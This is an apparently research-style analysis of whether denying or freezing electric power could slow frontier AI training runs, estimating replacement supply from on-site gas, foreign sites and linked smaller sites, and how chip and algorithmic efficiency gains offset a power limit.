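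### How fast one site can get power

The best-known fast build is Colossus 1 in Memphis, where xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. The grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW at first, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. By mid-2026, xAI had 1,498 MW of turbines running for Colossus 1 and 2, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a study by the research company Cleanview. The first generators arrived in June 2024, so xAI added an average of about 0.75 GW a year.

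Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that gigawatt data centers took 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI dates construction from permits and occasional satellite images, so a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW when it first appears to have passed 1 GW. These times also exclude any work before land clearing. The research firm SemiAnalysis says it can take more than four years to go from buying land to delivering a data center.

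At Epoch AI's range of construction speeds, one site adds 0.28 to 1 GW a year, so labs would need 3 to 11 sites under construction at once to add 3 GW a year. They are already building at that many. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's Stargate program alone was building at six US sites besides Abilene in April 2026.

A lab that loses power at a finished campus has a simpler problem because the buildings and chips are already there. Mobile gas generators can arrive on trailers and start within weeks. Conventional data centers have backup generators for their whole load, but these are meant for short outages. Many of Meta's AI sites have no backup generators.

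### On-site generation

Companies have ordered far more on-site generation than they have running.

| US on-site generation for data centers | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Operating, June 2026 (Thomas) | 2.0 GW |
| Operating, October 2026 (Thomas) | nearly 4 GW |
| Gas plants under construction, mid-2026 (Martos) | 16.9 GW |
| Firm equipment orders, September 2026 (Holbrook and colleagues) | 75 GW |
| All gas plants in development, mid-2026 (Martos) | 189 GW |

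The October figure comes from *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026), which found that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June. Martos counted projects for the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*. The data on orders come from a SemiAnalysis report, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Buyers ordered about 20 GW between April and June 2026 alone.

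The counts differ partly because they use different definitions. In June, Thomas counted 1.1 GW of on-site plants under construction, or 7.8 GW including plants with no visible generators yet at data centers already being built.

These figures all also overstate the power that data centers will receive, because a plant without a grid connection needs spare generators. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 1.4 GW of IT power and 2.58 GW of gas engines. Its New Mexico campus will have 1.3 GW of IT power and 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. If cooling and other needs add 20 percent to the IT power, each campus will have about 1.5 GW of generators for every gigawatt it needs. At that ratio, the 75 GW of generators on firm order would supply data centers with about 50 GW.

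Thomas expected about 3 GW of on-site generators to be running at the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW a year later, an increase of 2 to 10 GW, or 1.3 to 6.5 GW of facility power. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to support about 3 GW of IT power by the end of 2026 and that total to at least double in each of the next several years. That means at least 3.6 GW more facility power in 2027, a figure within Thomas's range. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to companies in this business and has been promoting on-site gas for more than a year, but Thomas's October count suggests that his own low estimate was too cautious.

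Developers ordered these plants to get around slow grid connections, so the plants would go ahead even without a denial. They still count as replacement supply because the stopping condition starts from the power a lab has on the day of the denial.

#### Ordering more turbines

A lab that orders a large gas turbine after losing power will probably wait at least three years for it. Worldwide orders reached 110 GW in late 2025, while factories could make only 60 to 70 GW a year, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* projects that manufacturing capacity will rise by more than half, to 102 GW a year by 2030, which could create a surplus if demand weakens.

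Three companies have about two-thirds of that capacity:

| Manufacturer | Yearly output | Backlog or wait |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 24 GW by 2028 | 80 GW at the end of 2025, with deliveries into 2029 |
| Siemens Energy | 15 to 16 GW this year | about 60 GW, a wait of about three years |
| Mitsubishi | not given | up to five years, with order books full through 2030 |

The GE Vernova figures are from Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. Siemens Energy's backlog is from S&P Global, and its output and waiting time are from the industry training company EUCI. The Mitsubishi figures are from an interview in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

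Utilities and foreign buyers want the same turbines, so data center developers have turned to smaller gas engines. The engine maker INNIO plans to increase its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030, and Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level. A lab can also buy another customer's place in the turbine queue. Holbrook and colleagues found one such sale at 16 percent above the original price, or 46 percent with all costs included.

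For the first two or three years, replacement power would come mostly from existing orders, engines and secondhand slots. New turbine orders would matter only if the denial lasted longer.

### Sites abroad

Labs could probably obtain another 1 to 2 GW a year in countries other than the United States and China. Those countries have about 19 percent of the world's AI power, or 7.6 GW. The world total grew by at least 10 GW in 2026, and perhaps by 20 GW because many chips sold in 2025 were not yet running at the end of that year. If the other countries received the same share of the increase, they gained 2 to 4 GW.

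Most of that capacity already has customers. The estimate of 1 to 2 GW assumes that American labs could outbid them for half of it, and a lab desperate for power might get more. Renting existing chips could take weeks, whereas a new large data center takes about 22 months to build, even in the Emirates.

Building abroad on the American scale would also require a big shift in investment. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects companies and governments to spend almost $1 trillion on data centers in 2026, with about $670 billion of that coming from the biggest US technology companies. It also finds that American projects move faster than foreign ones. Josh You wrote for Epoch AI in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow construction and disrupt AI investment in the Gulf.

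### Many smaller sites for one run

*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a study by Sevilla and Troynikov for Epoch AI, describes a 10 GW training run across 23 sites. That number appears in the text, the table of power plants and the list of assumptions, although the subtitle mentions "a dozen sites."

Each of the 23 sites would be next to an existing gas plant in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Together the plants could supply 10.03 GW. The largest, Rock Springs in Maryland, runs so rarely that it produces 2 percent of its potential annual output. Connecting the sites would take 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable and cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of constructing the data centers. Training across the linked sites would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

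The design makes scattered spare capacity usable for one run but adds no generating capacity, so a state that refused grid power to all AI data centers would block these sites too. A rule covering only sites of 1 GW or more would miss all 23, while a threshold of 75 MW, as in the Texas law, would catch every one. To stay under 75 MW, a lab would need at least 134 sites for the same run. Sevilla and Troynikov think runs across more than 1,000 sites are possible in principle but see little benefit except concealment.

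New sites of this kind would also take years. Grid requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI. If all 23 sites opened after 55 months, they would add an average of 2.2 GW a year. If the labs could avoid the queue and finish in two or three years, the average would be 3 to 5 GW.

| Source | Replacement supply | When it could start |
|---|---|---|
| On-site generation | 1.3 to 6.5 GW in 2027 | weeks for mobile generators, three to five years for newly ordered large turbines |
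| Sites abroad | 1 to 2 GW a year | weeks for rented chips, about two years or more for new sites |
| Smaller linked sites on the US grid | none if the state refuses them, otherwise 2 to 5 GW a year on average | two to five years |

If a lab already has several smaller sites, linking them can help sooner, because the lab can then use more of its existing hardware for the training run.

### Can labs pay to get power faster?

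*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, published by several Epoch AI researchers in December 2025, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The economic argument is that electricity costs so little compared with chips that AI companies can outbid other buyers or accept very inefficient generation. Ostrovsky makes the same argument and concludes that the United States will probably meet the demand.

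Generating electricity on site costs about $160 to $170 per megawatt-hour, at least twice what large customers typically pay for grid power, according to S&P Global. Powering a 1 GW data center this way for a year would therefore cost about $1.4 billion, roughly $700 million more than grid power. The data center itself costs about $30 billion to build, and Thomas estimates that it can earn $10 to $12 billion a year. A one-month delay would therefore cost at least $800 million in lost revenue, more than the extra cost of a year of on-site power.

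Holbrook and colleagues go further, estimating that an on-site plant costs $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power and that a lab can recover this from 20 days of revenue. Their estimate assumes annual sales of $100 billion per gigawatt, which looks far too high as an average. In May 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $45 billion, and its fleet was well above 1 GW. At Thomas's figure of $10 to $12 billion in annual revenue per gigawatt, the plant would pay for itself in five or six months, which is still very quick for a power plant.

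Critics of the cheap-power argument mostly accept these costs but doubt that money can shorten the wait. CSIS calls electricity the most binding constraint on American computing. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, found that turbines and the large transformers that connect power plants to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. They expect less than 10 GW of new gas plants to join the US grid in each of 2026 and 2027, because too few are far enough along in construction.

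Since 2020, developers in PJM have abandoned about 24 GW of power plants even after signing connection agreements, largely because of late equipment and problems with permits and financing. The median power plant that connected in 2023 had waited 55 months, up from less than 20 months in 2005, according to Works in Progress. Holbrook and colleagues expect data center construction to be short 288,000 workers in 2027.

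Some developers have used money to get around the shortage of turbines. They bought truck-mounted engines, refurbished equipment and fuel cells, and one ordered $1.25 billion of turbines from a company that was developing a supersonic airliner and had never sold a power plant. But when one lab pays to move up a queue, another customer waits longer. If every private lab lost power at once, they would bid against each other for the same equipment, and total deliveries would rise only as fast as factories could expand. Adding 10 GW of facility power in one year would require about 15 GW of generators, nearly a quarter of the world's current annual turbine output.

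The cheap-power argument was also about ordinary shortages, in which sellers want to sell. It gives good reason to expect labs to keep building when utilities are slow, but it is a weaker guide to what they could do if a state deliberately refused them power, because paying more wouldn't get them a grid connection the state had forbidden.

### Adding replacement supply to the stopping condition

Once a lab finds new power, the state must withhold more than F − N to slow its largest run. If R is the replacement supply the lab has obtained since the denial began, the condition becomes

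L > F − N + R

For the hypothetical lab with a 10 GW fleet and a 2 GW run, F − N is 8 GW. If the lab regained 3 GW a year, the state would have to withhold more than 9.5 GW after six months to stall the run, and more than 11 GW after a year, which exceeds the lab's entire original fleet. After eight months, the lab would have 2 GW of new power, enough to continue the run at full speed even if every original site were shut off.

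One lab might not get all of that supply. If five equal labs shared 3 GW a year, each would regain 0.6 GW a year. The table assumes that the cut comes on the first day of a 100-day run, new power arrives steadily, and the lab gives all of it to the run until the run is back at 2 GW.

| Power lost | Length with no replacement | Regaining 0.6 GW a year | Regaining 3 GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GW | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
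| 9 GW | 200 days | 175 days | 130 days |
| 9.5 GW | 400 days | 275 days | 168 days |
| 10 GW | never finishes | 493 days | 221 days |

Replacement power shortens training most after the deepest cuts. A lab that lost 9.5 GW would need 400 days to finish its run without new power, but less than half as long if it regained 3 GW a year. At that rate, a lab that lost all its power could finish in about seven months. If it regained only 0.6 GW a year, it would need 493 days, which is longer than the 14- to 15-month limit for a worthwhile run.

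To keep the lab from recovering, the state would have to block or disconnect about 250 MW of new power each month. If it blocked on-site generation as well as grid connections, labs could add power only at sites abroad, and the 3 GW a year would fall to 1 or 2 GW for all of them combined.

Assuming that new power arrives steadily is a simplification that favors the labs. New power often arrives hundreds of megawatts at a time, and a 3 GW plant that opened in December would not help a training run that had to finish in June earlier that year. The timing matters less over several years.

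The table also keeps the run at 2 GW. If the power needed for the largest run kept growing 2.2 times a year, the next year's run would need 4.4 GW. A lab that had lost its whole fleet would have regained only 3 GW by then, which is enough to repeat the 2 GW run. If it kept adding 3 GW a year, it would never catch up with the power needed for the largest run.

Under a power freeze, the same 3 GW would be growth that the state had failed to prevent. OpenAI might expect to add 6.5 GW of IT power in 2027. The 3 GW of facility power would support 2.5 GW of IT power, restoring almost two-fifths of that growth.

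### China's Bitcoin ban

In May and June 2021, Chinese authorities ordered Bitcoin miners to shut down. Miners run specialized computers that compete for new coins by guessing numbers. The total rate of guessing, called the hash rate, shows how much mining is going on. Researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had about 44 percent of the world's hash rate that May. The global rate fell by 38 percent in June, bottomed out in early July at about half its May peak, and was back near the peak by the end of the year.

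Much of the mining moved abroad. Between April and August 2021, the US share of the reduced global total rose from about 17 to 35 percent, Kazakhstan's from 8 to 18 percent and Russia's from 7 to 11 percent. Cambridge recorded no mining in China in July or August, but the Chinese share was back above 20 percent in September, apparently because miners had resumed work in secret.

Cambridge later estimated that Bitcoin used 89 TWh of electricity in 2021, an average of about 10 GW. If power use fell in line with the hash rate, the ban cut roughly 4 to 5 GW of demand, and miners replaced most of it in about six months. They probably needed somewhat less power afterward, since newer machines make more guesses per unit of electricity.

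The relocation of cryptocurrency miners is the closest precedent for a power cut, but frontier training would recover more slowly. Mining machines work independently, so their owners could ship them anywhere with cheap power and start them in small groups. The chips in a frontier training run have to work together, in buildings with heavy cooling equipment. Large AI sites are also harder to hide than mining operations because they show up in satellite images.

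AI labs would also have to replace a larger share of their power than miners did. After China's ban, the rest of the world had to expand its mining by a factor of about 1.8 to restore the total. The United States has about 70 percent of the world's AI power, so if it cut off all of that power, other countries would have to expand theirs by a factor of about 3.3.

Mining also recovered in total, but not at every company. Some Chinese miners sold their machines to foreign competitors. A similar outcome in AI might satisfy a government that wanted to weaken particular labs, but not one that wanted to keep frontier AI out of private hands.

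### Ireland and Singapore

Ireland and Singapore restricted new data centers without disconnecting old ones, so both cases resemble a power freeze.

In late 2021, Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin, but existing sites and those with signed agreements kept growing. Data centers used about 4 TWh in 2021 and 7 TWh in 2024, according to Ireland's statistics office, and their share of the country's electricity rose from 14 to 22 percent. Their average power use therefore grew from roughly 0.46 to 0.80 GW. If a state froze new applications but honored old contracts, AI labs' power use would grow in a similar way, because they have contracts for many gigawatts they don't yet use.

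Singapore paused approvals for new data centers from 2019 until January 2022, when its data centers had more than 1 GW of capacity. It then chose new projects very selectively, awarding about 80 MW in 2023. Developers turned to the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor, where the DayOne Nusajaya site has nearly six times the capacity that Singapore awarded in that round.

Much of the demand in both countries came from ordinary cloud services, some of which need to be close to their users. A lab could move training farther away because it doesn't have that constraint. But both freezes involved hundreds of megawatts in small markets with larger neighbors. A lab refused several gigawatts in the United States would not find a neighboring market large enough to replace them, as Johor was for Singapore.

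### State and local restrictions in the United States

Texas's audit is the largest American restriction of 2026, measured in gigawatts. It delayed requests for 474 GW, including about 427 GW for data centers, but much of that capacity was never likely to be built. Requests totaled only 63 GW at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Thomas, and developers often file several for the same project. The audit was also due to last only about four months.

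The effect of a restriction is clearer in individual projects. OpenAI and Oracle's New Mexico campus, Project Jupiter, first planned to use gas turbines, then switched to fuel cells after 7,155 public comments on its permits. On August 23, 2026, the state's supreme court halted the permit process for the new design. Construction of the campus's gas pipeline had not begun by its August completion date. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and the full 2.45 GW of generation in mid-2028, while the original target was 2027.

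In New Jersey, the data center company Nebius had trouble getting a permit for a 400 MW gas plant to power computing for Microsoft, so it switched to 328 MW of fuel cells. Permitting problems have delayed or changed plans for 2.85 GW of generators at these two sites, or about 1.9 GW of facility power at the usual ratio. If similar problems spread, as much as 8 GW of the on-site generation expected by the end of 2027 could arrive late, by Thomas's estimates.

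These delays resemble a denial of replacement supply more than of grid power, since both projects were trying to avoid waiting for the grid. Each delay also affected only one site, and the companies could build elsewhere. For example, xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2, which is in Memphis, across the state line in Mississippi.

A moratorium in Ohio came closer to a regional power freeze. From March 2023 to July 2025, the utility AEP Ohio signed no new agreements with data centers while it studied how to serve an expected 30 GW of additional demand. By mid-2026, Meta and the developer EdgeConneX were building 736 MW of on-site gas plants near Columbus, more than data center companies were building in any other state. That was about 2.5 percent of the 30 GW, though much of that demand was probably speculative and some developers presumably went elsewhere.

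## How far do better chips and algorithms undo a limit on power?

A lab under a power freeze could still advance at about 57 percent of its normal pace if chips and algorithms kept improving at their usual rates. This estimate is weakest on algorithms, since labs may find and exploit better ones partly because their computing keeps growing. If all algorithmic progress depended on that growth, the pace under a freeze would drop to about 23 percent.

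### What a freeze leaves

With training compute growing 4.2-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold, by older estimates, effective compute normally grows 4.2 × 3, or 12.6 times a year. Under a freeze, a lab that doesn't lengthen its runs can increase training compute only by using more efficient hardware. If hardware efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, effective compute grows 1.4 × 3, or 4.2 times a year. (It is a coincidence that 4.2 appears twice.)

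Comparing 4.2 with 12.6 directly would exaggerate the loss, because multiplying effective compute by the same factor adds roughly the same amount of capability each time. The fair comparison is between logarithms:

log 4.2 ÷ log 12.6 = 0.57

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives a sense of scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score rises about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, which works out to 15 points for each tenfold increase. The best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At 57 percent of that pace, they would gain 8 points a year. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 162, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

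To stop training runs from growing, a state would have to cut their power by 29 percent every year, since 1 ÷ 1.4 is 0.71. To stop effective compute from growing, it would have to cut power by 76 percent every year. At that rate, a 1 GW run would fall to about 240 MW after one year and 57 MW after two. The corresponding cuts in EPRI's worked example were 43 and 81 percent, because runs there also got 26 percent longer each year. A lab could get around the 29 and 76 percent cuts by lengthening its runs, but only until they reached the 14- to 15-month limit.

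The result also depends on how fast training compute would grow without a freeze, because a freeze takes less away from a lab that was expanding its runs slowly. Epoch AI's latest figure for that growth is 5 times a year, which would lower the pace under a freeze to 53 percent of normal. If the largest runs grew only as fast as sales of AI computing power, 2.5 times a year, the pace would be 71 percent.

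### How fast chips improve

The 40 percent figure comes from nine widely used AI chips released since 2019, and EPRI gives it a range of 30 to 60 percent. Across a larger set of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023, efficiency improved by only 26 percent a year. The larger set is statistically more reliable, but it includes many chips that no frontier lab would buy. Computers in general have become 30 to 55 percent more efficient each year since 1950, and EPRI expects no physical limit to impede this trend for at least another decade.

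Energy efficiency has improved faster for some chips than for others. Nvidia's B200 is 62 percent more efficient than the H100, which came out two years earlier, a gain of 27 percent a year. Google's sixth-generation chip was 67 percent more efficient than one it had released about a year before.

Efficiency gains in the chips running in 2026 are closer to the lower rate. In September 2024, Colossus 1 had about 720 H100s per megawatt of IT power. Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of nearly 1,200 per megawatt, an improvement of about 26 percent a year. Meta's Hyperion site should reach about 2,200 in January 2028, which would bring the yearly gain since Colossus 1 to 40 percent.

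Labs can also get more from a chip by training with less precise numbers. EPRI's upper estimate of 52 percent a year assumes a doubling from 8-bit training, but rounding errors and idle chips could make the real gain smaller. Labs may also have made part of this gain already, since DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit numbers in 2024. Nvidia's newer chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers at about twice the 8-bit speed on paper, so a second doubling is possible, but training at that precision is harder.

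A lab can gain each of these doublings only once, but a lab short of power would have a strong reason to do so early. One that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit training in the first year of a freeze could increase its training compute by a factor of 1.4 × 2, or 2.8. Better engineering would add less, since Meta used about 40 percent of its chips' theoretical speed when it trained Llama 3.1, and the best published figures for runs on that scale are around 55 percent.

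Uncertainty about how fast hardware efficiency will improve makes little difference to the pace of capability progress under a freeze. That pace is 52 percent if efficiency improves by 26 percent a year, and 60 percent if it improves by 52 percent. The uncertainty matters more to a state that wants to hold training compute level, which might have to cut power by 21 to 34 percent a year.

### Labs have to keep replacing their chips

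A lab benefits from more efficient chips only once it installs them. The 57 percent figure assumes that the lab replaces all the hardware behind its largest run with the latest generation every year. The next table shows the effect of replacing only the chips that use a given share of the run's power each year, starting with the oldest. It assumes that all the chips are new when the freeze begins and that each year's chips are 40 percent more efficient than the last.

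| Share refitted each year | Training compute after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Pace of progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.40 times | 1.96 times | 3.84 times | 57% |
| Half | 1.20 times | 1.68 times | 3.29 times | 51% |
| A quarter | 1.10 times | 1.34 times | 2.49 times | 47% |
| None | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | 43% |

Replacing chips slowly reduces a lab's growth mainly early on. A lab that refits a quarter of its power each year gains 10 percent more computing in the first year. Once the last of the original chips is gone, its computing grows by 40 percent a year, as fast as that of a lab that replaces everything every year, but it remains about 15 months behind that lab.

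Most labs could probably keep their largest training run on new chips. That run uses roughly a fifth to a quarter of a lab's fleet while it lasts, so a lab that replaced a quarter of its fleet each year could do the run entirely on new chips and use the older ones for experiments and users.

A freeze would also free up money to replace old chips. A lab that had expected to grow from 1 GW to 2.3 GW in a year would already have planned to buy chips for the extra 1.3 GW, and refitting its existing 1 GW would take fewer. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, a little faster than performance per watt, so filling the same megawatts with the newest chips should cost about the same each year.

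The lab would have to write off expensive hardware after a year or two, but it could sell the old chips to someone who had power for them. Buildings could be a bigger problem, because newer chips often come in denser racks that need liquid cooling, and the lab can't use a hall's power while refitting it. A state could also slow replacement by restricting chip sales, but it would then be relying on a limit on chips as much as a limit on power.

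### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency differ far more than those for hardware. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of hundreds of models. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Other estimates seemed to confirm it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical essay, quotes a guess of about fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about threefold from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracked the falling price of a given benchmark score and excluded the part of the decline due to cheaper hardware.

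Newer estimates are mostly higher. In February 2026, Anson Ho, who worked on the original study, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is now tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. His figure counts better training data as well as better algorithms, and includes later stages of training that the older study left out. He warns that labs no longer publish how much compute they use and that models may do better on benchmarks than in real work.

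| Algorithmic gain per year | Normal growth in effective compute | Growth under a freeze | Pace under a freeze | Yearly power cut needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8.4 times | 2.8 times | 48% | 64% |
| 3 times | 12.6 times | 4.2 times | 57% | 76% |
| 10 times | 42 times | 14 times | 71% | 93% |
| 50 times | 210 times | 70 times | 79% | 99% |

If Ho's tenfold figure is right and progress would continue at that rate without more power, a state would have to cut a run's power by 93 percent every year to keep capability from rising. A 1 GW run would be cut to 5 MW after two years.

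The highest estimate, about sixtyfold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The estimate is for how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has reached it. Matching a capability is easier than reaching it first, partly because developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of an earlier language model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation doesn't help a lab surpass the best existing model.

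The right rate therefore depends on the government's purpose. If it wants to keep its own project ahead of private labs, the slower frontier rates apply. If its project already has a dangerous capability and it wants to keep that capability out of private hands, the catch-up rate applies. At sixtyfold a year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take less than 2 × 10²⁴ a year later, and a power limit would have to be tiny to block a run of that size. Labs would find distillation harder, however, if the project kept its models secret.

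### Does algorithmic progress need more computing?

In the calculation so far, algorithms improve every year regardless of the limit on power. That may be wrong, because some algorithms help only when a lab trains larger models, and researchers need computing power to find new algorithms.

#### Gains that appear only at scale

The evidence for the first reason comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small language models with and without various improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Most of the changes made since 2017 saved little. Combined with other small improvements, they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, and the saving was about the same at every model size tested.

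The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, saved a larger share of compute in larger runs. Compared with LSTMs, the earlier design, it cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at one level of performance and 29 at a higher level. Extending that trend to the largest runs of 2023 gives a factor of about 350. A change in the balance between model size and the amount of training data also saved more in larger runs. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed for 2012 to 2023.

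Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas could then have come from two old ones, which yielded more as labs trained ever larger models. If training runs stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop too. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on energy, chips or the legal size of a run could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

The simplest way to include this in the freeze calculation is to assume that the saving from better algorithms grows as a fixed power of training compute. The logarithm of the yearly algorithmic gain is then proportional to the logarithm of yearly compute growth. Under a freeze, training compute grows 1.4-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold, and log 1.4 ÷ log 4.2 is 0.23. The algorithmic gain therefore falls from 3-fold a year to 3^0.23, or about 1.3-fold. Effective compute grows 1.4 × 1.3, or about 1.8-fold a year, which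 is 23 percent of the normal pace on a log scale.

This 23 percent figure would be the same even if algorithms normally improved tenfold a year, because hardware and algorithms both slow to the same fraction of their usual rates. The state's job also becomes much easier, because the 29 percent yearly cut that keeps training compute constant would now keep effective compute constant too.

#### How much weight can those experiments bear?

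The older study looked for the same effect and judged it negligible. But it relied on published results from models that differed in many ways, and Ho now thinks scale matters a good deal. His main objection to the newer study is how far it extrapolates. Its experiments went up to about 10¹⁸ operations, and fewer than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while its conclusions are about runs of around 10²³.

The choice of baseline matters too. Gundlach and colleagues calculate an efficiency gain of about 63 percent a year when they compare modern transformers with LSTMs, but no yearly gain when they compare them with ordinary transformers. No frontier lab has used LSTMs for years. Their study also ends in 2023, before reasoning models and most of the recent work on reinforcement learning, and it didn't test improvements in data experimentally. The 88 percent figure describes the past decade's architecture, and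 labs may be improving in other ways now.

Recent experience supports that objection. Ho observes that capabilities rose in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the most likely explanation. If the usual relation between compute and ECI holds, a gain of 14 points a year corresponds to multiplying effective compute by about 8.6 each year. If the largest runs barely grew, most of that increase would have to come from algorithms and data.

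That year is a poor guide to the effects of a power freeze, though, because the labs' fleets kept growing even if their largest runs may not have. OpenAI's capacity tripled in 2025, and part of the new computing went to research. A state that froze a lab's whole fleet would stop that growth as well.

#### The computing behind new ideas

Many better algorithms can be found with little computing. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 back to the papers that introduced them. Half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100 chips each, which together draw about 12 kilowatts at Colossus 1's rate of power use per chip. A quarter needed almost no computing beyond brief tests, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

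Barnett concluded that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the number of operations needed for a typical innovation has grown 2.5-fold a year, and by 2028 the median could reach 10²⁴ operations on about 1,000 H100s. Those chips would draw around 1.5 MW, and on Grok 3's hardware the experiments would use about 1 gigawatt-hour.

That is very little compared with a lab's fleet. Even if a lab ran a hundred failed projects of the same size for every success, together they would use as much energy as a 1 GW site uses in four or five days. A freeze on a lab's power, and most reductions in it, would leave plenty for this kind of research.

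Barnett's method probably underestimates how much computing a frontier lab's research takes, because it counts only published experiments and leaves out later tests of whether an idea still works in a large model. Ho describes reports from inside the labs that many ideas look good in small models but fail in large ones. OpenAI spent nine-tenths of its 2024 research computing budget on work other than final training runs, and it is unlikely to have done so if a few kilowatts had been enough.

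#### What a frozen research budget would do

An economic model by Cunningham and colleagues can be used to estimate the effect of losing that growth. In the model, the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is set by growth in research effort, which combines researchers and computing. By their rough figures, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year.

Suppose salaries make up a third of research costs, as one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests, and computing makes up the rest. If staff kept tripling each year but computing grew only 1.4-fold, research effort would grow about 1.8-fold. Algorithmic progress would gradually slow to the same rate, and the pace under a freeze would settle at about 37 percent of normal. That percentage would be lower if extra researchers were of little use without extra computing. Cunningham and colleagues also cite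 an attempt to measure how well researchers and computing can substitute for each other, but it was inconclusive.

| Assumption about algorithmic progress | Algorithmic gain under a freeze | Pace under a freeze | Yearly power cut needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs no growth in computing | 3.0 times | 57% | 76% |
| Half depends on larger runs | 2.0 times | 40% | 52% |
| Follows research effort, as in the economic model | 1.8 times | 37% | 43% |
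| 88 percent depends on larger runs | 1.4 times | 27% | 34% |
| Depends entirely on larger runs | 1.3 times | 23% | 29% |

The last column assumes that algorithms become less useful when runs shrink, just as they become more useful when runs grow. For a frontier lab in 2026, the middle rows look more realistic than either end. The bottom rows seem less likely because labs have improved a good deal without larger runs. But their chip fleets were growing fast at the time, so the top rows seem less likely too.

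#### Would researchers adapt?

All of these figures come from a period when leading labs could get more computing power every year, so their researchers had good reason to look for ideas that work best in very large models. Under a long freeze, they would look for different ideas. Barnett expects scarcity to push researchers toward smaller experiments and methods that suit smaller models. Academic groups already work this way to some extent.

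Cunningham and colleagues describe both possibilities. In the most pessimistic version for the labs, effective compute is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the lab can train a larger model. But the historical pattern may result from labs' choices, and a lab with a fixed amount of compute might develop algorithms that make better and better use of it.

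Ho doubts that such algorithms are easy to find, since labs would already have a use for them. This argument is fair for very large gains but less convincing for moderate ones, because a company that can double its computing power every few months has little reason to assign scarce researchers to using what it has more efficiently.

A small episode at OpenAI shows how quickly a lab can redirect its work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted its Astra models to more secure research systems in August 2026. Over the following week, the computing that a group of reinforcement learning projects used for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Researchers made up for about 85 percent of the drop by running other models on the freed chips, but OpenAI did not report whether this work was as valuable.

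### AI systems as researchers

AI systems now do part of the research that improves algorithms, which could raise the threefold or tenfold rate even if power stayed fixed. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day a person worked. Udinmwen (2026), covering a later OpenAI report in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, writes that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They passed 79 percent of the checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of the coding tasks for systems that serve users.

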